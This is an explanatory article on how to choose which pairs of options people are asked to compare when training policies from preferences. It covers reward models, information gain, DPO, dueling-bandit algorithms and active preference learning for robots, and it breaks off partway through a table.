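# Choosing which options to ask humans to compare when training a policy from preferences

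## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system to do things that people can judge but cannot easily specify. People compare two examples of what the system does and record which they prefer, and training then shifts the system towards the preferred kind. RLHF is best known for its use in chatbots, but researchers also apply it to simulated robots and video games. The system being trained is usually called the policy, whether it produces a robot's movements or text.

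Training from preferences matters most where a program can't check the result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), points out that a program can often check results in mathematics and coding. Developers can then train on the outcome of the check. No program can check whether an explanation is clear or a tone is kind. People have to judge that, and their judgments cost money, so developers need a procedure for choosing which comparisons are worth paying for.

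### The training loop

Take a chatbot and the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" One round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The policy generates several answers, say four. Along with the answers to other prompts, they form the candidate pool.
2. A selection rule picks two of the four. This pair is the query. (Papers also call the rule an acquisition function or a query strategy.)
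3. A person reads both answers and marks the better one. The mark is the label.
4. The label joins the training data of a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score. The score should track how much people would like the answer.
5. Training adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and the next round begins with answers from the adjusted policy.

Answers from the current policy are "on-policy". According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, practitioners generally assume that these are the best answers to label. Models phrase answers differently, so labels on another model's answers may not cover the kinds of answers this policy produces during training. In practice, people use "on-policy" loosely for data from the current family of models.

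The real loop is also slower than the list suggests. AI developers often buy labels from outside firms, and Lambert's example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000. A typical contract lasts six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and buyers expect to throw out a good part of the early batches. A selection rule therefore has to choose a whole batch of pairs before any of the answers come back. This is harder than picking one good pair. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) found in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* that rules designed for single picks fill batches with redundant pairs.

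Each label provides little information for its cost, because a choice between two options holds at most one bit. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) gives this as the reason why learning from comparisons can take thousands of questions. Labels are also unreliable. Melo and colleagues put the usual rate of agreement between labellers at 60% to 75%, compared with 50% for random choices. People still use comparisons because it is much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

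The number of possible queries grows quickly with the number of options, because $n$ options form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Four answers form 6 pairs, and a thousand clips of a robot moving form 499,500 if any clip can be compared with any other. A chatbot's answers are normally compared only with other answers to the same prompt, which keeps the total down, but 10,000 prompts with four answers each still produce 60,000 pairs.

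One way to avoid the expense of human labels is to use a simulated judge, a model that supplies the labels in place of people. In robotics research, the judge can be a simple program that looks up each option's true reward in the simulator and picks the option with the higher one. For chatbots, it is usually another language model, with instructions on what to look for. Liu and colleagues report results in which such labels match human ones on summarisation and dialogue at far lower cost, with the caveat that any bias in the judge passes into the policy. Manning's edition of Lambert's textbook gives the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias.

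Simulated judges are useful for testing selection rules because they can answer any query a rule selects. But they can also make a rule look better than it is. A judge that looks up true scores will always order two nearly equal options correctly, where people would split almost evenly, so questions about close pairs will seem more productive than they would be with human labellers.

### From scores to probabilities

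Nearly all of this work rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every option $i$ has a score $r_i$, and that the chance of a person preferring $i$ to $j$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a larger gap between the scores moves the probability closer to 0 or 1. Adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we cannot tell from comparisons alone whether the answers are good in absolute terms.

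Suppose the reward model scores the four answers about the wine stain as follows: 2.0 for A (a clear list of steps), 1.6 for B (the same advice at greater length), 0.5 for C (a vague answer), and −1.0 for D (which recommends a hot iron). The table shows what the Bradley–Terry model predicts for each pair. Its last column is the answer entropy, which measures how unpredictable the label is. If one answer is preferred with probability $p$, the entropy is $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 bit when $p = 0.5$ and falls to 0 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

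| Pair | Score gap | Chance that the higher-scored answer wins | Answer entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| B and C | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| A and C | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| C and D | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| B and D | 2.6 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| A and D | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Training fits the scores by finding the values that make the recorded labels most probable. Each label raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability the model had given the opposite result. That probability is 0.40 if A beats B but only 0.05 if A beats D, so the second result hardly moves the scores.

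The model is convenient, but people do not really behave this way. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert notes that preferences drift, depend on how someone frames the choice, and can be circular on complicated matters. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

### Why an unpredictable answer may teach nothing

A label can be hard to predict for two different reasons, and more labels help with only one of them. So although the label for A and B is the hardest to predict in the table, that alone doesn't make it the best one to ask for. Some researchers argue for choosing the pairs whose labels are hardest to predict. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases its method on the intuition that near-ties, pairs whose two options have almost equal scores, are the most ambiguous and therefore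 informative.

Imagine two answers that are identical except that one opens with "Hi" and the other with "Hello". Labellers will split down the middle. The answer entropy is 1 bit, and after a thousand labels it will still be 1 bit. This is noise in the answers. Now imagine an answer that recommends a cleaning product absent from all the earlier labels. The reward model's prediction may again be near 0.5, but only because it has nothing to go on, and a few labels would settle the matter. This is model uncertainty, doubt about the true scores that more labels would reduce. (The literature calls noise "aleatoric" uncertainty and model uncertainty "epistemic".)

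A single reward model gives one number per answer, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. The common solution is to train an ensemble of several reward models in parallel from different random starting points, sometimes on different samples of the labels. The models' predictions should agree where the labels determine the scores and vary where they don't.

Say an ensemble has ten members, and for one pair all ten put the chance of a win at 0.50. The answer entropy of their average prediction is 1 bit, and so is the entropy within each member. For another pair, five members give 0.95 and five give 0.05. The average is still 0.50 and its entropy is still 1 bit, yet each member taken alone is nearly certain, with an entropy of only 0.29 bits. One label will count heavily against half of them. Subtracting the members' own entropy from the total leaves 0 bits for one pair and 0.71 for the other.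 *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure uncertainty in reward models, sets out the same split of the answer entropy into model uncertainty and noise. For an ensemble of $K$ members whose predictions for a pair are $p_1, \dots, p_K$, it comes to

$$\text{information gain} = h(\bar{p}) - \frac{h(p_1) + \dots + h(p_K)}{K}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the predictions and $h$ is the entropy formula used for the table. The first term on the right is the answer entropy. The second estimates the noise that would remain if the true scores were known. What is left is the part due to model uncertainty, and its usual name is the information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty from one label.

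Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) turned this subtraction into a selection rule in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. The rule looks for queries where the overall prediction is uncertain but each plausible setting of the parameters gives a confident answer. They warn that rules based on total entropy alone can repeatedly select queries whose labels are merely noisy. The slides for Stanford's textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give a simpler version, in which the model should be unsure of the answer and the human should find the question easy.

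So the 0.97 bits for A and B do not settle whether that pair is worth comparing. If the gap of 0.4 rests on hundreds of labels for similar answers, most of the 0.97 is noise. If the gap is little better than a guess, it is well worth asking people to compare the two. The 0.28 bits for A and D are uncertain too, because they assume that D's score of −1.0 is about right.

An ensemble only estimates model uncertainty, and for language models the estimate has sometimes been poor. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested ensembles on artificial data where they knew the noise exactly. Disagreement within the ensemble was only weakly related to the reward model's actual errors, and on real human labels they found no significant gain from choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement. Melo and colleagues got better results two years later by also favoring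 variety among the prompts. Their rule needed 33% fewer labels than random choice on one set of human preferences and 68% fewer on another. They measured how well the preference model predicted people's labels, but did not train a chatbot with it.

### From labels to a policy

There are two main routes from labels to a better policy. In the older one, reinforcement learning from a reward model, the policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (most often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes the high-scoring answers more likely in small steps. Because the reward model is imperfect, the objective also penalises drift from a reference policy, normally the chatbot as it was before this stage. The policy is trained to maximise its average score minus $\tau$ times a measure of the drift, so a larger $\tau$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. A labelled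 pair affects the policy only through the reward model, which can generalise from that pair to thousands of answers that no person ever sees.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in May 2023, drops the separate reward model. It starts from a mathematical fact about the objective just described. The best possible policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer $y$ by $e^{r(y)/\tau}$ and rescales so that the total is 1. Turned round, this gives the score in terms of the policy:

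$$r(y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two scores, so the constant cancels. DPO can therefore fit the policy directly to the labels, as if the policy were its own reward model. Suppose training has tripled the probability of answer A and halved that of D. The implied score gap is $\tau(\log 3 + \log 2)$, about 0.18 when $\tau$ is 0.1, and the implied chance that a person prefers A is 0.54. If A is labelled the winner, training widens the gap further. DPO is much simpler to run than the older pipeline. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that many groups were struggling to build open versions of that pipeline when DPO arrived. DPO trains the policy on the texts of the pair selected for comparison, so the choice of pair affects the policy directly rather than through a separate reward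 model.

### What a query is for

A selection rule can aim to learn a reward model that is accurate over all options, find the best option, or supply pairs that train the policy well. In the wine stain example, each goal would lead to a different choice of pair to label next.

When the goal is to score every answer accurately, any pair may be worth comparing. If the scores of C and D are the least certain, the label should go to that pair, even though nobody would want to send either answer to a user. Someone who only wants the best answer can ignore C and D and use the label on A and B, the contenders, or on any other answer that might still turn out to be better. Stanford's *Action*, a chapter of the same textbook, draws this contrast between measurement, which treats uncertainty as something to reduce, and reward maximisation, which treats it as something to manage while making good choices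 now. Work on reward maximisation often counts regret, the total shortfall in quality of the options shown during learning.

An accurate reward model does not guarantee a good policy. Lambert notes that developers train reward models to classify preferences correctly, which is a proxy for the quality of the resulting policy. Liu and colleagues explain how a reward model can classify well and still lead to a poor policy. During training, the policy moves towards the answers that score highest, including some that the reward model overrates. It may end up producing text unlike anything in the labelled data, and the reward model can misjudge such text even if it is accurate on ordinary pairs. This is a reason to use labels on the kind of answer the policy is starting to produce, even if the reward model becomes somewhat less accurate elsewhere.

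DPO gives a more direct reason to choose a different pair. A label on A and B would raise the probability of one good answer at the expense of another, and by the table's figures it would favour the lower-scored one 40% of the time. A label on A and D adds almost nothing to the reward model's accuracy if the scores are right, but it gives the policy a dependable example of what to do and what to avoid. Experiments are needed to tell whether A and D is the better pair to label, and which selection rule does best can depend on the measure used. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a system for choosing which pairs of chatbot answers to label, gives separate results for each rule on reward-model benchmarks and on the performance of policies trained on the chosen pairs.

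## Comparing an option with the current favourite

Search engines gave researchers an early reason to choose comparisons carefully. A company may have several methods for ranking search results and want to find the one its users like best. Users don't score the results, and raw clicks are misleading because people tend to click on whatever is at the top. But a site can interleave two rankings, merging their results into one list, and see which ranking's results get more clicks. This is a fairly reliable way to tell which of the two is better.

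The judges here are customers, and whenever the site tries a bad ranking, someone gets bad results. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) sets the task of finding a nearly optimal ranking method from noisy comparisons without showing clearly bad results along the way. The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. In the ordinary bandit problem, a gambler sees how much each play pays and has to divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might turn out to be better. In the duelling version, the learner picks two options at a time and sees only which one wins.

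Their own algorithm already compared a favourite with a challenger. It represents each ranking method as a long list of weights. At each step it nudges the favourite's weights in a random direction to make a challenger, compares the two, and moves the favourite a little way in that direction if the challenger wins.

Most later work assumes a fixed list of $K$ options, called "arms". Option $i$ beats option $j$ with a fixed probability $p_{ij}$ that the learner doesn't know. The learner may also compare an option with itself, which turns out to be important.

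### Counting regret

Regret measures how much worse the options on show are than the best one. If the best option beats $i$ with probability $p_{*i}$, then $i$ has a gap of $p_{*i} - \frac{1}{2}$. The gap is 0 for the best option itself and approaches 0.5 for an option that almost always loses to it. Showing $i$ and $j$ together adds both gaps to the total:

$$\text{regret} = \left(p_{*i} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \left(p_{*j} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

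Some papers halve this sum, which makes no difference to the order of the pairs.

Take three ranking methods, A, B and C (unrelated to the answers about the wine stain). A is good and well measured, with 50 comparisons. B is nearly as good but has only 20. C is clearly worse.

| Pair | Labels so far | True chance that the first wins | Regret per comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | A won 6 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
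| A and C | A won 36 of 40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| B and C | B won 8 of 10 | 0.88 | 0.45 |

One more comparison of A with C adds as much regret as eight of A with B, and would teach the learner little more. Comparing a good option with a poor one still adds regret. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) observe in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that the learner has to select two nearly optimal options to keep regret small.

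This depends on counting both gaps. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues also define a "weak" regret that counts only the better option's gap. Under that definition, the learner could compare A with C any number of times without adding regret. Counting both gaps suits interleaved search results, where users see a mixture of both rankings.

These methods also differ from rules that look for near-ties anywhere, because they aim to keep regret low. Yue and colleagues point out that if three poor and almost indistinguishable options meet early in a knockout tournament, finding the best of them would take a huge number of comparisons, each at close to the maximum regret, and the result would be useless. A low-regret learner has to drop all three after as few comparisons as possible.

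If A is the best option, comparing A with itself is the only comparison with no regret. But the resulting label is random and gives no information, so a learner that settles on A too soon will never discover if B is better. The rules below differ mainly in how they determine whether B is still worth checking.

### Relative upper confidence bound

Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, give every option the benefit of the doubt. Their rule, RUCB for short, replaces each observed win rate with an optimistic one:

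$$u_{ij} = \frac{\text{wins of } i \text{ over } j}{n_{ij}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{n_{ij}}}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the two have met, $t$ is the current step and $\alpha$ is a constant, which they set to 0.51 in their experiments. The bonus shrinks as a pair collects labels and grows very slowly while the pair waits. At each step the rule does the following:

1. It keeps every option whose optimistic win rate is at least 0.5 against all of its rivals. Each of these could still be the best.
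2. It picks one of them at random as the favourite.
3. It picks as challenger the option with the highest optimistic win rate against the favourite. The favourite itself is also a candidate, at exactly 0.5.
4. It shows the pair and records the winner.

At step 61 of the example, the optimistic win rates come to:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
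| B | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

Some optimistic win rates exceed 1 because the formula has no cap. C cannot be the favourite because even its optimistic win rate against A is only 0.33, which leaves A and B. The best challenger to A is B, at 0.86, and the best challenger to B is A, at 1.06, so the rule shows A and B whichever one it picks as the favourite.

Optimism makes it easy for an option to become the favourite, and then makes it hard for the favourite to be compared with itself instead of another option. A is compared with itself only once the optimistic win rates of B and C against it have both fallen below 0.5, by which time A is very probably the best. C can still be compared with A later, because its bonus keeps growing with $\ln t$, but with 40 comparisons on record and a win rate of one in ten, that can't happen until about step 280,000.

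Zoghi and colleagues tested the rule on 64 simple ranking methods from a search dataset. They estimated every $p_{ij}$ from 4,000 simulated interleaved comparisons per pair, then used those estimates to simulate duels among 16, 32 or 64 of the methods. RUCB finished with five to ten times less regret than the strongest earlier algorithm they tested, and reached higher accuracy in roughly a fifth of the time.

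### Double Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses random draws instead of optimistic estimates. The learner draws one plausible version of the facts at random, given the evidence so far, and acts as if it were true. It therefore picks an option with a 27% chance of being the best about 27% of the time. In *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, Wu and Liu (2016) sample twice per comparison, once to choose each option.

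Their algorithm keeps a separate probability distribution for each pair of options. If $i$ has beaten $j$ six times and lost four times, the distribution for $p_{ij}$ is Beta(7, 5), a bell-like curve centred a little below 0.6. One step goes like this:

1. Use RUCB's optimistic win rates to count how many rivals each option could plausibly beat, and keep only the options with the highest count.
2. Draw a value of $p_{ij}$ for every pair. Among the options still in, the favourite is the one that beats the most rivals according to these draws.
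3. Draw again, this time only for the favourite's own pairings. The challenger is the option with the highest drawn chance of beating the favourite, leaving out any that almost certainly beats it already. The favourite stands in at 0.5, as before.

In the example, A and B survive step 1. The draws have A beating B about 73% of the time, so A is the favourite in 73% of cases and B in most of the rest. The second round of draws then produces these pairs:

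| Pair shown | Share of steps |
| --- | --- |
| A and A | 53% |
| A and B | 39% |
| B and B | 7% |
| B and C | under 1% |
| A and C | practically never |

The algorithm stops comparing A with C because, after A has won 36 of their 40 comparisons, essentially no draw has C ahead. Perhaps more surprisingly, it compares A with itself more than half the time, even though the contest between A and B isn't settled. These comparisons add no regret, so the algorithm has no reason to avoid them, but someone who pays for each label does.

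The elimination in step 1 helps when one option beats every other, but only 50.1% of the time, while a second loses narrowly to it and always beats the rest. Counting wins among random draws will usually favour the second option, because many of the first one's narrow wins come out as losses in the draws. The elimination step removes the second option once it has been compared with the first often enough. Wu and Liu found that this step rarely takes effect under practical conditions.

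The experiments used five ranking methods from a Microsoft search dataset and averaged results across 500 runs. When one method beat all the others, the algorithm had much lower regret than nine earlier algorithms, including RUCB. It also performed well when feedback arrived late and in batches, as labels from a contractor do.

### The version for language models

Keeping a count for each pair doesn't work for a chatbot, because every prompt brings new answers that nobody has compared. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a simplified double Thompson sampling, which keeps the two random draws but makes them from an ensemble of ten reward models. It performed best of the four selection methods tested in the paper with a simulated judge. The language model first writes 100 answers to a prompt. The selection rule picks a reward model at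 random and takes the answer it scores highest, then repeats this step to get a second answer. If the two answers are the same, the rule redraws the second up to 30 times. If they still match, it chooses the second at random from all 100.

The challenger now only has to be the answer that some reward model scores highest, rather than one picked specifically because it might beat the favourite. This version also drops the elimination steps, and Wu and Liu's regret bounds don't cover it. Because each reward model assigns scores, no single draw can contain circular preferences, whereas the original could draw A over B, B over C and C over A.

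The ban on comparing an answer with itself probably makes the biggest practical difference. Suppose seven of the ten members score A highest and three score B highest. The simplified rule will compare A with B almost every time, whereas the original would have spent half its steps comparing A with itself. But if all ten members score A highest, the redraws fail and the simplified rule compares A with a random option, which could well be a bad choice such as C. The original would have kept comparing A with itself, since there was nothing more to gain.

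### Holding one side fixed

Another approach is to keep one option fixed and search for its best opponent. Yue and colleagues' Interleaved Filter algorithm picks an option at random as the favourite and repeatedly compares it with each of the others in turn. It drops any option that the favourite beats with high confidence. When an option beats the favourite with high confidence, that option becomes the new favourite and the process starts again with those that remain. A few favourites therefore take part in far more comparisons than the other options.

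Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, asked whether the large existing stock of ordinary bandit algorithms could do the work. These algorithms need a payoff for each option, and a duel provides only a winner. A win could count as 1 and a loss as 0, but an option's win rate depends on whom it plays, and if the opponents keep improving, the same option will seem to get worse. Their algorithm, Doubler, gets round this by changing the opponent rarely:

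1. It divides time into periods of 2, 4, 8, 16 comparisons and so on.
2. Throughout a period, it draws the left-hand option at random from the options that appeared on the right in the period before.
3. An ordinary bandit algorithm chooses the right-hand option, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It starts from scratch in each period.

Against a fixed mix of opponents, the best option has the highest win rate, so the bandit algorithm chooses it more and more often. That option then appears on the left-hand side of most comparisons in the next period.

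Suppose the last period settled on A. The left-hand option is now almost always A, while the right-hand option is chosen without using earlier results, so A, B and C are each tried there at least once. C wins about one time in ten and soon stops being chosen, so most of the period's comparisons are A against B and A against A. Unlike the other rules, Doubler discards its results for C after each period and has to test C again in the next.

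Ailon and colleagues offer two alternatives. MultiSBM keeps a separate bandit algorithm for each possible left-hand option and moves the right-hand option to the left for the next comparison, so it never has to discard earlier results. Sparring uses two bandit algorithms, one to choose the option on each side, and rewards the one whose option wins. Both sides keep changing, which Doubler avoids, and Ailon and colleagues couldn't prove that the two algorithms won't get stuck on poor options. Yet Sparring had the lowest regret in all 16 of their simulated settings, each with six options.

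### What the regret bounds say

Up to constant factors, each bound limits how fast total regret can grow over $T$ comparisons of $K$ options. $\Delta$ is the gap between the best option and the runner-up, and $H$ is the sum of 1/gap over all options except the best.

| Rule | Regret grows at most like | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interleaved Filter | $(K/\Delta) \log T$ | A consistent ranking of all options; $T$ known in advance |
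| RUCB | $K^2 + K \log T$ | One option beats every other |
| Double Thompson sampling | $K^2 \log T$ | No two options exactly tied |
| Double Thompson sampling, refined | $K \log T + K^2 \log\log T$ | One option beats every other (or nearly so); a further no-tie condition |
| Doubler | $H \log^2 T$ | Chance of winning rises in a straight line with the difference in value |
| MultiSBM | $H \log T$ for large $T$ | As for Doubler |

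The RUCB entry gives the bound as Busa-Fekete and colleagues report it. The bound in the 2013 version of the RUCB paper has a logarithmic term for every pair of options, so it grows faster with $K$. Doubler has an extra logarithm because it restarts its search in each of about $\log_2 T$ periods, and each search adds up to about $\log T$ to the regret.

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles $\log T$, so the average regret per comparison approaches zero as $T$ grows. Yue and colleagues proved that, in general, no algorithm can improve on $(K/\Delta)\log T$ by more than a constant factor.

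Because $\Delta$ is in the denominator, the options closest to the best one add the most regret. By RUCB's formula, ruling out an option with a given gap takes about $0.51 \ln t / \text{gap}^2$ comparisons with A. In the example, that means 23 comparisons for C and 1,500 for B by about step 1,500. Each comparison with C adds eight times as much regret as one with B, but B needs 64 times as many comparisons, so its total regret is eight times as large (75 against 9). Most of the regret comes from telling the best option from the second best, a difference hardly any user would notice.

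I would not be right to rank the rules by this table, since the papers measure regret in different ways.

 

Wu and Liu compare options by how many rivals each one beats, while Ailon and colleagues compare them by hidden values. All of the bounds assume that the same $K$ options recur and that preferences stay fixed. These assumptions are reasonable when comparing a handful of ranking methods, but less so for a chatbot whose answers change with every prompt and round of training.

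### Circular preferences

There may be no single best option, because preferences can go in circles. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head to head, but none exists if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A Copeland winner is an option that beats the most others, and *Copeland Dueling Bandits* notes that at least one always exists. In the A, B, C example, all three options are Copeland winners, with one win each.

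Zoghi and colleagues looked at subsets of 64 real ranking methods and found several circles, so the chance of a consistent ranking fell quickly as the subsets grew. But more than 97% of the subsets at every size had a Condorcet winner, because a circle among the other methods doesn't stop one method from beating them all.

In *Optimizing with comparisons*, a post on Arbital, Paul Christiano proposes what a learner should aim for when there is no overall winner. He starts with the difficulty of rating actions. A fair rating depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done, and raters often have no absolute sense of how good something is. Ratings also have to be sensitive enough to reward small improvements, which conflicts with the need to keep them consistent from one occasion to the next. Comparing two actions avoids much of this difficulty. Christiano expects comparisons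 to help most early in training, when all the outputs are bad and would get similar ratings.

In his scheme, both options are independent samples from the current model. A function $C(a, a')$ is positive if $a$ is better and negative if $a'$ is. Training adjusts the model to make $a$ do better against $a'$, while treating $a'$ as fixed. The next pair comes from the adjusted model, so the opponent improves along with the learner. Both options should gradually become good, much as a low-regret learner's do, even though the scheme doesn't search for an informative challenger. Unlike Sparring, it needs only one learner, which supplies both options.

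Comparing options with the current favourite leads towards the best option if preferences are consistent. If they are circular, Christiano treats the comparison as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If training converges, it reaches the game's minimax equilibrium, where the model produces a mixture of options that no opponent can beat on average.

For example, a model might answer in one of three styles. People prefer brief to thorough 60% of the time, thorough to friendly 60% of the time, and friendly to brief 80% of the time. The equilibrium is 60% thorough, 20% brief and 20% friendly, and every style wins half its comparisons against that mixture. Thorough answers have the largest share because they are the only ones that beat friendly answers. If the mixture had fewer of them, a model could win more than half its comparisons against it by always being friendly.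 Copeland's method would rank the three styles equally because it counts how many other styles each one beats, and each beats one.

Christiano thinks that if comparisons are all we have, the equilibrium is the only answer that could be sensible, though he concedes that it may not be. His main argument for it is that, for any option in the mixture and any proposed replacement, there is some plausible opponent against which the original does better. The post reports no experiments, and the proviso about settling down matters because simple learning rules can go round a circle of this kind indefinitely.

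### When poor options cost nothing

Regret is the right measure when the people giving feedback are also the people the system is meant to serve, such as search users, who get a worse search when they are shown C's results. A paid labeller, by contrast, loses nothing by reading a bad answer, and the label costs the same whichever pair is shown.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe an alternative to regret that fits paid labelling better. It measures how many comparisons the learner needs to identify the best option, and each comparison counts the same however poor the options are. Comparing A with C is still wasteful once the result is clear, but the learner no longer has to avoid C when a comparison involving it would help. Comparing A with itself, which is ideal in terms of regret, becomes the worst choice because it provides no information.

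The case for comparing options with the current favourite assumes that the aim is to find the best option. A policy in training can also learn from clearly bad answers, but a rule that avoids selecting them will supply few. *ActiveUltraFeedback* found that double Thompson sampling produced worse training data than rules that look for large differences in quality.

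## Robots that ask questions people can answer

Like paid labellers, people who teach a simulated robot lose nothing by seeing poor options, so the aim is to learn their preferences from as few comparisons as possible. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to do this that became popular in robotics.

Comparisons suit robots because demonstrations are awkward. Sadigh (2017) sets out the same method in more detail in the doctoral thesis *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, and points out that people can't coordinate seven joints of a robot arm at once. Drivers can show a car how they drive, but not how they would like it to drive.

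### Ruling out weights

The options are trajectories, which are complete movements such as a few seconds of driving. The method describes each trajectory $\xi$ by a short list of features, $\Phi(\xi)$. For a simulated car, these might be how well it keeps to the middle of its lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from another car. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

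The weights $w$ express how much the person cares about each feature. A nervous passenger would put a large weight on distance from other cars. The designer chooses the features, so the robot only has to learn the weights.

At the start, all weights up to a fixed overall size are equally likely. After each answer, the learner multiplies the probability of every possible $w$ by the chance that someone with those weights would have given that answer, according to the Bradley–Terry model. Weights that pointed strongly to the opposite answer lose most of their probability. Normally one would then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. Without the rescaling, the total shrinks, and the amount lost is the "volume removed". The selection rule looks for the pair that removes the most volume even if the person gives the less helpful answer:

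$$\max_{A,\,B}\ \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(A \mid w)],\ \ \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(B \mid w)]\,\big\}$$

Here $P(A \mid w)$ is the chance that someone with weights $w$ picks A, and $\mathbb{E}_w$ is an average over the current distribution of $w$. The chances of A and B add up to 1, so the average of $1 - P(A \mid w)$ is the predicted chance that the person picks B. The rule therefore favours the pair whose answer is closest to 50:50, as a rule based on answer entropy would.

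The method builds both trajectories from scratch instead of picking them from a candidate pool. It adjusts the car's steering and acceleration, the starting positions, and the other car's movements until the score stops improving. This can produce situations that recorded driving seldom contains, such as a choice between two bad outcomes. In a driving simulator, Sadigh and colleagues found that the method learned the reward faster than methods that didn't choose queries actively or didn't build them from scratch.

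Building a query takes time, though. In a study with 15 people in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), each query took about 45 seconds to build, and several participants complained about the wait. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had already suggested producing ten queries at once. To avoid ten near-identical questions, one of their methods keeps the 200 best of 500,000 random pairs, finds the two most similar, drops the lower-scoring one, and repeats until ten are left. People wait less but have to answer more questions, because the learner can't use their answers to choose later questions in the same batch.

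### Identical options get the top score

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, showed that no query scores higher on volume removal than one whose options are all the same trajectory. The proof is short. Suppose a query has $K$ options, and let $\bar{p}_k$ be the predicted chance, averaged over $w$, that the person picks option $k$. That answer would remove a volume of $1 - \bar{p}_k$, so the expected volume removed is

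$$\sum_k \bar{p}_k (1 - \bar{p}_k) = 1 - \sum_k \bar{p}_k^2 \le 1 - \frac{1}{K}$$

The inequality holds because $K$ numbers that add up to 1 have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. If the options are identical, each has a chance of exactly $1/K$ of being chosen, and the query reaches the limit. (The proof as printed squares the probabilities before averaging them, but the rule doesn't compute that quantity in practice.) With two options, the limit is 0.5, and maximising this expected volume selects the same pair as the 2017 formula.

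Similar pairs cause the same trouble. For example, a household robot might need to learn how fast a user wants it to reach for a plate, when the preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. With volume removal, the robot may ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. People can't see that difference, although an accurate answer would rule out half the range. Most people could choose between 2 and 8 metres per second, and that choice would also divide the range at 5 metres per second, assuming that people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal.

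Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the search, which can return a pair that is only locally optimal. Such a pair may be more informative than the true optimum, so a perfect search could have produced only useless questions.

### Subtracting the person's uncertainty

Their replacement is information gain, which Houlsby and colleagues had turned into a selection rule eight years earlier. Let $H(w)$ be the uncertainty about the weights, measured as entropy, and $H(w \mid q)$ the uncertainty that we expect to remain after the answer $q$. The information gain is the difference between them. The remaining uncertainty equals $H(w, q) - H(q)$, where $H(w, q)$ is the uncertainty about the weights and the answer together. Substituting this and regrouping gives

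$$H(w) - H(w \mid q) = H(w) + H(q) - H(w, q) = H(q) - H(q \mid w)$$

The right-hand side is again the learner's uncertainty about the answer, $H(q)$, minus the person's own uncertainty when giving it, $H(q \mid w)$, so a question that people find hard scores lower.

Here is how this works for three pairs:

- **Identical:** every possible $w$ gives A a chance of 0.5.
- **Evenly split:** half of the weights give A a chance of 0.9, and the other half give it 0.1.
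- **Unevenly split:** 70% of the weights give A a chance of 0.95, and the other 30% give it 0.05.

| Pair | Average chance of A | Learner's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Expected volume removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
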